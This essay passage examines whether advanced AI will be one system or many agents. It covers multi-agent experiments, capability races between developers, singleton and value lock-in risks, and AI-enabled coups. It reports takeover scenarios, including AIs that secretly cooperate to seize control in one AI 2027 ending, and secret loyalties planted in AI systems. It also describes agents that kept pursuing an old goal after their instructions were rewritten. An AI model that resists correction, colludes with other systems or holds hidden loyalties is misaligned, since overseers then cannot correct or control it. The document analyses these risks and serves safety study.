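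Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether the behaviour improves accuracy by altering the internal activity of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers had found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more common.

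Debate may not be the reason the model's accuracy doubled. When the researchers strengthened other conversational patterns at random, accuracy rose only about four points more than when they strengthened random non-conversational ones. Much of the gain must therefore come from something specific to surprise, which may simply make the model stop and reread what it has written, as a person working alone also does. The model did check its results more often, but in a statistical analysis, checking, planning and similar habits accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement.

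Training experiments give more support to the idea that conversation itself helps. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more self-questioning and more conflicting ideas. In another experiment, they first showed models either dialogues between several characters or monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model shown dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one shown monologues. For another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

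Training on dialogue seems to help models learn faster, but it may not always raise their final level of performance. A Qwen model given no examples at the start eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one, and developed conversational habits along the way.

Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Either way, a single system supplied the perspectives, so the results give some support to the third premise but not to the conclusion that advanced AI will be many agents. A single system also avoids the overhead of sending messages between agents. But it can't get new information just by arguing with itself, and its imagined critics may share its blind spots, as copies of one model do.

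### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts, comment and vote, offers a test of whether large numbers of agents are enough to produce collective intelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed their own agents on the site, disguised as ordinary members, to post three kinds of task.

The hardest tasks were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that was difficult for even the best models at the time. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread across several comments. In one post, for example, the problem was to find a basketball player's total score over four years, and separate comments gave the games per year and the points per game. In the easiest task, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers.

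| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents | What the other agents achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Three discussions reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the sequence |

The discussions answered 0.14% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 alone and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Nearly all of this gap arises because most questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussions were right three times and the two models five and seven times, which is too small a difference to mean much.

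However, more than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and often just praised the question. Li and colleagues removed any direct answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models to see if the discussion helped them. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

On the arithmetic problem, the agents could use one another's information but rarely tried. Twelve comments contained attempts at a solution, and 11 of those succeeded by combining facts that other agents had posted.

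Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone, and it clearly didn't on Moltbook, where two million agents hardly read each other's posts. This fits Henrich's model of human skill, in which the population that matters is the number of people who learn from one another, because Moltbook's population was very small by that measure.

The test is much weaker evidence about organised teams. Moltbook's agents had no shared goal and nothing to gain by answering a stranger's exam question, and many people would ignore such a question too. The test posts may also have attracted unusually little attention, since popular posts on the site drew replies from almost ten agents on average. But even popular discussions rarely got beyond a single round of replies.

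### How OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

The controlled tests favoured teams of fewer than ten agents, yet OpenAI used about 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), OpenAI split them into groups that tried different approaches. The agents in each group could communicate, run code and search a stored copy of the internet.

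Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. When they got a promising result, OpenAI moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and began sharing useful findings between groups. Its coding agent, Codex, collected promising results for use in later prompts.

People also helped connect the groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The arrangement resembles the partly connected human groups in Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment, which kept several lines of work going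 and combined them later.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they must have spent most of their effort working rather than talking. A large group organised this way can avoid much of the communication that overwhelmed the small debating teams.

The main benefit was probably speed. Assuming a single agent wrote 100 tokens a second, it would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. The 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A comparison at equal computing power doesn't account for this difference, which may be decisive for anyone who needs an answer within a week.

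OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price.

Nobody knows how much of the success came from having so many agents. OpenAI did not report testing one agent, or 100, with the same total budget. It also used a new internal model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so both the better model and the larger group could have contributed. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of brains and culture in human evolution.

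The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is even harder to use as evidence. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was a collaboration between a person and a model, so counting it for or against teams of agents would require knowing how many agents Alpöge used and how they shared the work.

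### When a team is worth having

Teams do best when their members can work on different information at the same time. Each agent can then fill its context with, for example, one company's filings or one approach to a proof, and pass on only what the others need. When every agent needs the same information, each has to read it separately, so a single agent with a large enough context will usually be more efficient.

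Long sequences of dependent steps are harder to divide among agents, because each agent needs to know exactly what the others have done. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, agents' views of their situation overlapped by only 34%. An agent that acts on an outdated view can spoil every later step. More communication doesn't necessarily fix this. In hybrid teams, which had the most complicated structure, misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what made up 12.4% of errors, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

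A lead agent can also stop mistakes before they reach the final answer. In centralised teams, 8.3% of errors involved forgetting something already established, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Independent teams had no such check. Kim, Gu and colleagues report that these teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Across the six benchmarks, single agents failed about 53% of the time and independent teams 63%, or about 1.2 times as often.

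Combining different models to catch mistakes had mixed results. In a small trial on finding information online, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Debating teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members. Some mixed teams did better. For example, a team in which a weak Anthropic model led stronger ones scored 42%, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. A critic that is often wrong can do more harm than good, even if its mistakes differ from those of the models it checks.

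Large numbers of agents are most useful when answers are easy to check. In the example of ten agents that each succeed 20% of the time, the team reaches 89% only because a program can recognise a correct answer. Without a way to check, picking one of the ten answers at random still succeeds only 20% of the time. Voting helps only when the correct answer is the most common one.

Mathematics therefore suits teams unusually well. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a computer can check a finished proof in Lean. A business strategy or a new law has no equivalent test, and its effects may take years to appear. The success on Navier–Stokes is good evidence that large teams can solve problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence that they would do as well at running a company or a government.

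## What would decide whether one AI system or many hold power?

OpenAI directed all 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes, and it would have had just as much control over one stronger model that found the proof alone. Whether one party ends up in control therefore depends less on the number of agents than on how far that party gets ahead of the others and whether it can use its lead to overrule them.

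### A three-month lead

Suppose two AI developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If we measure capability in months of progress at the present pace, the leader is three units ahead. The leader's models then become good enough at AI research to double its pace. The follower's models reach the same level three months later, and its pace doubles too. During those three months, the leader gained six units and the follower three, so the gap grew from three units to six.

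If neither developer speeds up again, the gap stays at six. If each developer's pace instead keeps doubling every three months, the gap keeps doubling too.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 42 | 18 | 24 |

After nine months, the follower is still only three months behind, but the leader is ahead by what used to be two years of progress. At a steady pace, the capability gap is the time lag multiplied by the pace, so a follower has to halve its lag whenever the pace doubles to keep the gap from widening.

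Nobody knows how long such a run could last. Genewein and colleagues discuss hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as AI improves, but they note that bottlenecks usually make such growth level off into an S-curve. An early plateau would close the gap again, because the leader would slow down first and the follower would reach the same level three months later.

### Turning a lead into control

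Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that one project's chance of gaining this advantage depends on the speed of the take-off, AI's transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If one project starts its take-off three months before another and each take-off lasts one month, the first finishes before the second starts. If each lasts three years, the two overlap for 33 months, and neither project may ever be able to overrule the other.

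Besides better AI, a party that wanted to dominate the world would need physical or economic means, such as weapons, robots, factories or a great deal of money. It would have to neutralise the nuclear weapons of several states, some of which keep missiles on submarines that are hard to find. It would also have to act before anyone cut off its electricity or chips. Unless the AI was pursuing its own goals, the party's leaders would have to be willing to do this, and the AI would have to obey them.

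The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not become a singleton. It had few bombs at first, another world war would have been terribly destructive, and its government did not want one. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that an AI might be less restrained than a human government, since it may not have people's caution or internal disagreements. That is plausible for an AI acting on its own goals, but less so for one that obeys a company with a board, employees and laws to follow. A superintelligence might also find less destructive ways to gain power than war. The nuclear case shows that a four-year lead can fail to produce domination, but not that every such lead would fail.

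### The gap between developers in late 2026

Public rankings show no developer with anything like a decisive advantage. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on an index of nine evaluations. On 18 November, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's new model third with 61 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and all three models appeared within ten days.

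The lead changed several times in 2026. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. Google's best model ranked tenth in early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the new model scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range. By 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first.

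Google went from tenth to first in eight weeks. That jump overstates how fast it caught up, because it had been developing new models all along and had missed a planned June release of its flagship model. Still, a rival with enough money and expertise can evidently recover from a poor position.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are further behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall widened from 3 points to 12. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The new index relies more on private questions, so the gap may have widened because open-weight developers had tuned their models to the public ones. Points do not translate directly into months, but Google gained nine points on the same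 index between Argon and Carbon, which came out four weeks apart.

These rankings leave out models that companies use only internally. If the leader's best model never reaches the public, its rivals could look much closer than they are.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

From August to October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR used unusual access to Anthropic's internal models and data to examine whether AI was accelerating the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

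Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

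METR's estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and it is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The unreleased models make the acceleration clear, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

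At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead equals almost six months of progress at the old rate. If Anthropic alone had sped up this much for a full year, it would have gained nearly 11 months of old-pace progress on everyone else. Public rankings show no lead close to that size. Rivals may have sped up too, or Anthropic's advantage may lie mostly in models it hasn't released.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

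Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning goes in three steps:

1. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, then algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total without extra compute (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra's own range is about 2 to 3 times.
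2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with great uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Neither figure measures progress well, since people misjudge their own speed and code can be bad or unnecessary. But both fit Cotra's conclusion that a large increase in research labour speeds up AI progress by a much smaller factor.

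### What rivals can learn or steal

A follower can narrow the gap by learning what the leader did. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected this kind of leakage to keep developers close together. Companies now publish much less about their best models, and Anthropic's redactions show that it expects even indirect evidence about its research to help competitors.

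When a company sells access to a model, competitors can use it to improve their own. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model can acquire some of the stronger one's skills even if its developer doesn't know how the original company produced them. Artificial Analysis notes that Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards against queries that appeared to be for distillation. A company could prevent distillation more reliably by keeping its model private, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for chips.

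Researchers who change jobs can bring unwritten knowledge, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A new employee's knowledge can save a company months of work on a dead end, but the company still needs access to a data centre.

Theft can transfer much more at once, because a model's parameters can be copied as a file. A thief with enough chips could run the stolen model immediately and use it for AI research. But the copy would not include improvements the leader made after the theft. If the leader improves its model twice as fast, the copy falls behind twice as quickly, unless the thief can improve it at a similar pace or steal again.

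The spread of knowledge therefore limits a leader's advantage only if it is fast enough. In the worked example, a follower would cancel one doubling of the pace by cutting its lag from three months to six weeks. After three doublings, it would need a lag of about 11 days. Job moves and scientific papers spread knowledge too slowly for that, so distillation and theft would matter more in a fast take-off.

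### Who can pay for the chips

Compute is harder to copy than an algorithm. If spending on AI hardware keeps growing at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, 2.5-fold a year, a developer that spends $1 billion this year would need to spend nearly $100 billion five years from now to keep the same share. Few companies or countries could afford that.

Commercial success can also reinforce a lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that buys more compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. A company growing tenfold a year would take about two and a half years to catch up with one that started ten times larger and grew fourfold a year. Such growth cannot continue for long, but it could let one developer outspend the rest during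 an important period.

Compute also limits what AI researchers can achieve. In Cotra's simple model, a rival with nine times as much compute for experiments could match a leader that had used AI to multiply its research labour by nine. A company with the best models could therefore lose its lead to a rival with more chips.

The cost of any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly, which works against the concentration of power. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a given AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The agents' work on Navier–Stokes, which would have cost $6.5 million at public prices, would cost about six dollars after ten years. Genewein and colleagues expect such abilities to become a commodity, with buyers able to switch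 between suppliers.

They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where each side needs a better model than its opponent's. A struggle for control of the world would be such a contest. Cheap access to last year's best model would help people cure diseases or run businesses, but it might not protect them from someone with this year's best model.

### Governments can spread power or concentrate it

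Even a company with far better AI than anyone else has its data centres in some country, whose police or army could shut them down. Its chip supply is also vulnerable. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments could therefore obstruct almost any developer if they acted in time.

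In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend using this influence to keep power dispersed. They want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the best AI. They worry about takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as well as by the AI itself.

Other policies would have mixed effects. American restrictions on chip exports can hold back Chinese developers without reducing competition among American ones. A pause for only the leading developer would let the others catch up, while a pause for every developer would leave their order unchanged. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the unredacted METR report from Anthropic. That would give the government more information about the company's lead without necessarily revealing it to competitors.

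A government could also combine private developers' rival projects into one that it controls, in order to win a race with another country. The state itself would then become the most likely singleton.

### Forecasts with different winners

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an influential argument against the single all-powerful agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His model, Comprehensive AI Services, consists of many systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating text or designing a chip. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. AI would still speed up AI research, but the improvement would happen across an industry rather than inside one agent that rewrites itself. "Patchwork AGI" is a more recent version of this idea.

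Drexler was right that developers would automate AI research task by task. But one general model can now do most of those tasks, and a few companies own the best models. The AI services he described would disperse power only if they had different owners and customers could replace any service.

The four pathways to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe would distribute power differently. Scaling favours whoever can afford the most chips. A paradigm shift favours whoever discovers the new method, and might help a small developer overtake a rich one if the method needs little compute. Coordination among agents could strengthen either one company's fleet of agents or a market of agents with many owners. Recursive self-improvement helps the leader most, because the leader can speed up its own progress before others can do the same.

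*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of recursive improvement. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to automate AI research and pulls ahead of its American rivals. China steals one of the models and remains a competitor. OpenBrain's workforce at one stage includes 200,000 copies of a single model, so the scenario has both a dominant developer and an emerging collective superintelligence.

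The scenario starts with several powerful AI projects, but control becomes more concentrated in both of its endings. In one, the American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate and build a shared successor, which takes over. In the other, the US government forces the trailing American companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to roughly 75%. But coding agents improved faster than they expected. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding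 had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's assessment had a larger effect on the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If AI caused 80% of a 90% speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario, and they now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update depends heavily on one company's uncertain estimate. It concerns the speed of progress, so it gives little new evidence that one developer will leave the others behind.

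MacAskill and Moorhouse analyse growth in total research effort rather than a race between companies. They estimate that efficiency gains let the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers each year, and that the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort grows 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be 13 times as large by the end. They expect this growth to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with slower gains in fields that need long or expensive experiments.

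Who benefits depends on what the extra research improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips or helps build more chip factories. The software loop could run inside one company on chips it already has. Building factories takes longer and involves suppliers in many countries, so more parties would have time to respond and some bargaining power.

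| Forecast | Who would probably hold power | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Many owners | Specialised services from different suppliers outperform general models |
| Scaling | The few parties with the most chips | Larger training runs keep producing large gains |
| Paradigm shift | Whoever finds the new method, until it spreads | A small developer overtakes richer ones |
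| Coordination among agents | One fleet's owner or many owners | Better-organised teams beat stronger single models on equal budgets |
| *AI 2027* | One or two leading projects | The leader's internal models pull steadily away from its rivals' |
| Software explosion | Probably one company | Progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in compute |
| Chip and factory explosion | Several companies and countries | Progress slows whenever the chip supply does |

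METR's finding that compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration is early evidence for a software explosion. However, the top of the public rankings changes often, which is evidence against a runaway leader so far. A better test would compare the internal models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now and again in six months. If the same company were ahead both times and its lead in capability had doubled, the danger of a singleton would be much greater than the public rankings suggest.

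## What does alignment require if all the agents share one set of goals?

If one company's lead kept doubling until nobody could overrule it, the company might run its affairs with a single monolithic system or with a million copies of one model. The two cases are much alike for alignment, because every decision serves the same set of goals. The outcome depends on whether those goals are right and whether anyone can still change them if they are not.

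### What gets easier

If all the agents share one set of goals, developers have only one set to get right. How much this helps depends on how much damage one bad system could do in a world of good ones. Suppose each set of goals has a 10% chance of being dangerously wrong. With one set, the chance of disaster is 10%. With ten independent sets, the chance that at least one is wrong is 65% (1 − 0.9^10), but the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. One set is therefore much safer if a single bad system could cause a disaster, for instance by releasing an engineered disease, but ten sets are safer if the good systems can contain the bad ones.

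Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve several problems besides arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. Rival powers might also race to colonise space and burn up its resources on the way, as one of Hanson's models predicts. Competition could favour whatever spreads fastest, even if nobody values the result, and a singleton could change the conditions so that something better succeeds. A singleton set up in advance could also share out the benefits of a powerful technology before one group seized them, though Bostrom acknowledges that such a group might itself become a singleton.

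A singleton would also give AI developers more time. A company with a three-month lead may skip safety tests because a delay would let its rivals catch up, while a singleton could put off a risky project for years. But this benefit comes from the singleton's control, and shared goals alone wouldn't provide it, since a company whose agents all agree can still have rivals.

Some of these benefits may not require a singleton. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes treaties that AI would enforce. Two countries would each build their military and police AIs to uphold the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. They could avoid war without either ruling the other, but the checks would require a far better understanding of AI systems than anyone has now.

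### One mistake, everywhere

The main danger of a singleton, Bostrom writes, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours' success gives reformers something to copy. None of this can happen under a singleton, because no independent society exists outside it.

If all the agents shared one set of goals, errors in those goals would be especially hard to notice. If training taught a model to raise people's reported satisfaction instead of their actual welfare, every copy, in every hospital and ministry, would make the same mistake, and the official figures would look excellent. A monolith would have the same problem. If another system with different goals were running a neighbouring country, people could compare the two countries and see that something was wrong.

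Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This variety would help the singleton discover bad policies, but it would help less with bad goals, because the singleton would judge the societies by those same goals.

### Value lock-in

A mistake that nobody outside can correct might last a very long time, a danger researchers call value lock-in. *What is lock-in?* reports a simple definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they do not change. Riedel later worked with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman on a broader definition, which MacAskill adopts and which does not require a single ruler. Under this definition, global value lock-in happens when powerful parties could have ended up with many different values before some moment, but are likely to end up with only a much smaller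 range of values after it.

Past rulers could not lock in their values because they died, their successors disagreed with them, and their institutions drifted. MacAskill, summarising the work by Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant power could use AI to avoid all three:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI control of the police and army, or builds every police and military system to obey the constitution.
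3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check whether the working systems still have the same goals.

The last step, passing goals from one generation of AI to the next, matters most. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of passing on its goals without important change, the chance that they survive 1,000 generations is only about 37%. Errors need not build up if every generation is instead compared with the stored original. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means. But this would also preserve any mistake the makers had built into the original.

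A dictator could go further. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. If most future minds are designed AIs, a regime could design its citizens to be loyal and might not need to watch them.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, and the mechanism depends on alignment techniques that nobody has yet. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects to the word "forever", arguing that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That is a fair correction, but a billion years is still a very long time. A constitution could also include a procedure for changing its own values, so lasting institutions need not freeze today's opinions, but people would have to get that procedure right.

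### Is there only one attempt?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is the best-known source of the argument that alignment must succeed on the "first critical try". He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeat it in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

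Engineers usually learn from failures. When a weak AI misbehaves, for example, people can study what went wrong and retrain it. But if an AI strong enough to take over tries to do so, there may be nobody left in a position to retrain it. Developers can therefore test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and good behaviour from those systems is limited evidence of how an AI that could take over would behave.

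The usual reply is that AI arrives through many releases, so no single release has to be perfect if progress stays gradual. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, and developers fixed that kind of fault in later models. Anthropic described a similar procedure in 2025. Its researchers would look for signs of misalignment, roughly identify the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would then release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, or change plans if they kept failing in the same way.

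A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that gradual progress does not remove the difference between failures people can learn from and a case where "failure kills the observer". This is correct, but lessons from the last system people can correct should mostly carry over to the first one they cannot, if the two are closely alike. Faster progress makes them less alike. Repeated attempts also help only with faults that the tests can find. A developer who retrains a model until the warnings stop may be left with faults the tests miss.

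The distribution of power matters too, because a very capable but misaligned system can still be corrected if governments can shut down its data centres and rival systems can oppose it. The last chance to correct it comes when no one can overrule it or its owner any longer, which need not be the moment it surpasses human ability. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

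### An AI's goals or its owner's

An AI that obeys the wrong people could be just as dangerous as one whose own mistaken goals prevail. Better alignment reduces the danger of AI takeover, but it can make a human takeover easier if "aligned" only means the AI does what its owner wants.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight and officials have to carry out orders, so both can stop a coup by refusing. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group might exploit this:

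- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally and not to the law.
- The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons far better than anyone else.

They recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against such uses, have their models audited for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments set out how officials may use advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. An army that relied on two suppliers would be harder to take over, because hidden loyalties in one company's AI would affect only part of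 it.

These safeguards work best before anyone has a decisive lead. For example, a government cannot buy from two suppliers if only one is capable. People would want military AI to refuse a commander's unlawful order but accept retraining if its goals turned out to be wrong, and these two demands can conflict. Obedience to whoever is in charge is not enough, so developers need to specify who may change the AI's goals and by what process.

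The two dangers can also combine. A commenter in the *AI-Enabled Coups* discussion points out that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take power for itself.

### Do copies keep the same goals?

All of this assumes that a fleet of copies acts on one set of goals. The copies start with the same parameters, but they have different contexts, memories and roles once deployed.

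Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested the effect of context with a simulated hedge fund. They told agents to maximise profit, then sent messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

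Another test by Menon and colleagues is closer to the problem of correcting a fleet. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its main instructions to make the goal cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Sonnet switched when it could reason before acting. Newer models may do better, and an owner could announce the change more clearly. Still, a correction that works on a fresh copy could fail on one with a long history.

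*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

Memories can change behaviour too. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift, and then set them professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The notes affected the actions of all eight models, which made worse choices at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for agents with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that memories about a user also shifted models' reasoning when they gave open-ended advice. Further training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

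Agents can come into conflict without any of them acquiring a new ultimate goal. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that copies with the same character can hold contradictory beliefs because they have had different experiences. Two copies that both want to prevent a blackout might therefore give a power station opposite orders. Their owner could fix that by sharing information between them, but this would not help if their goals had diverged.

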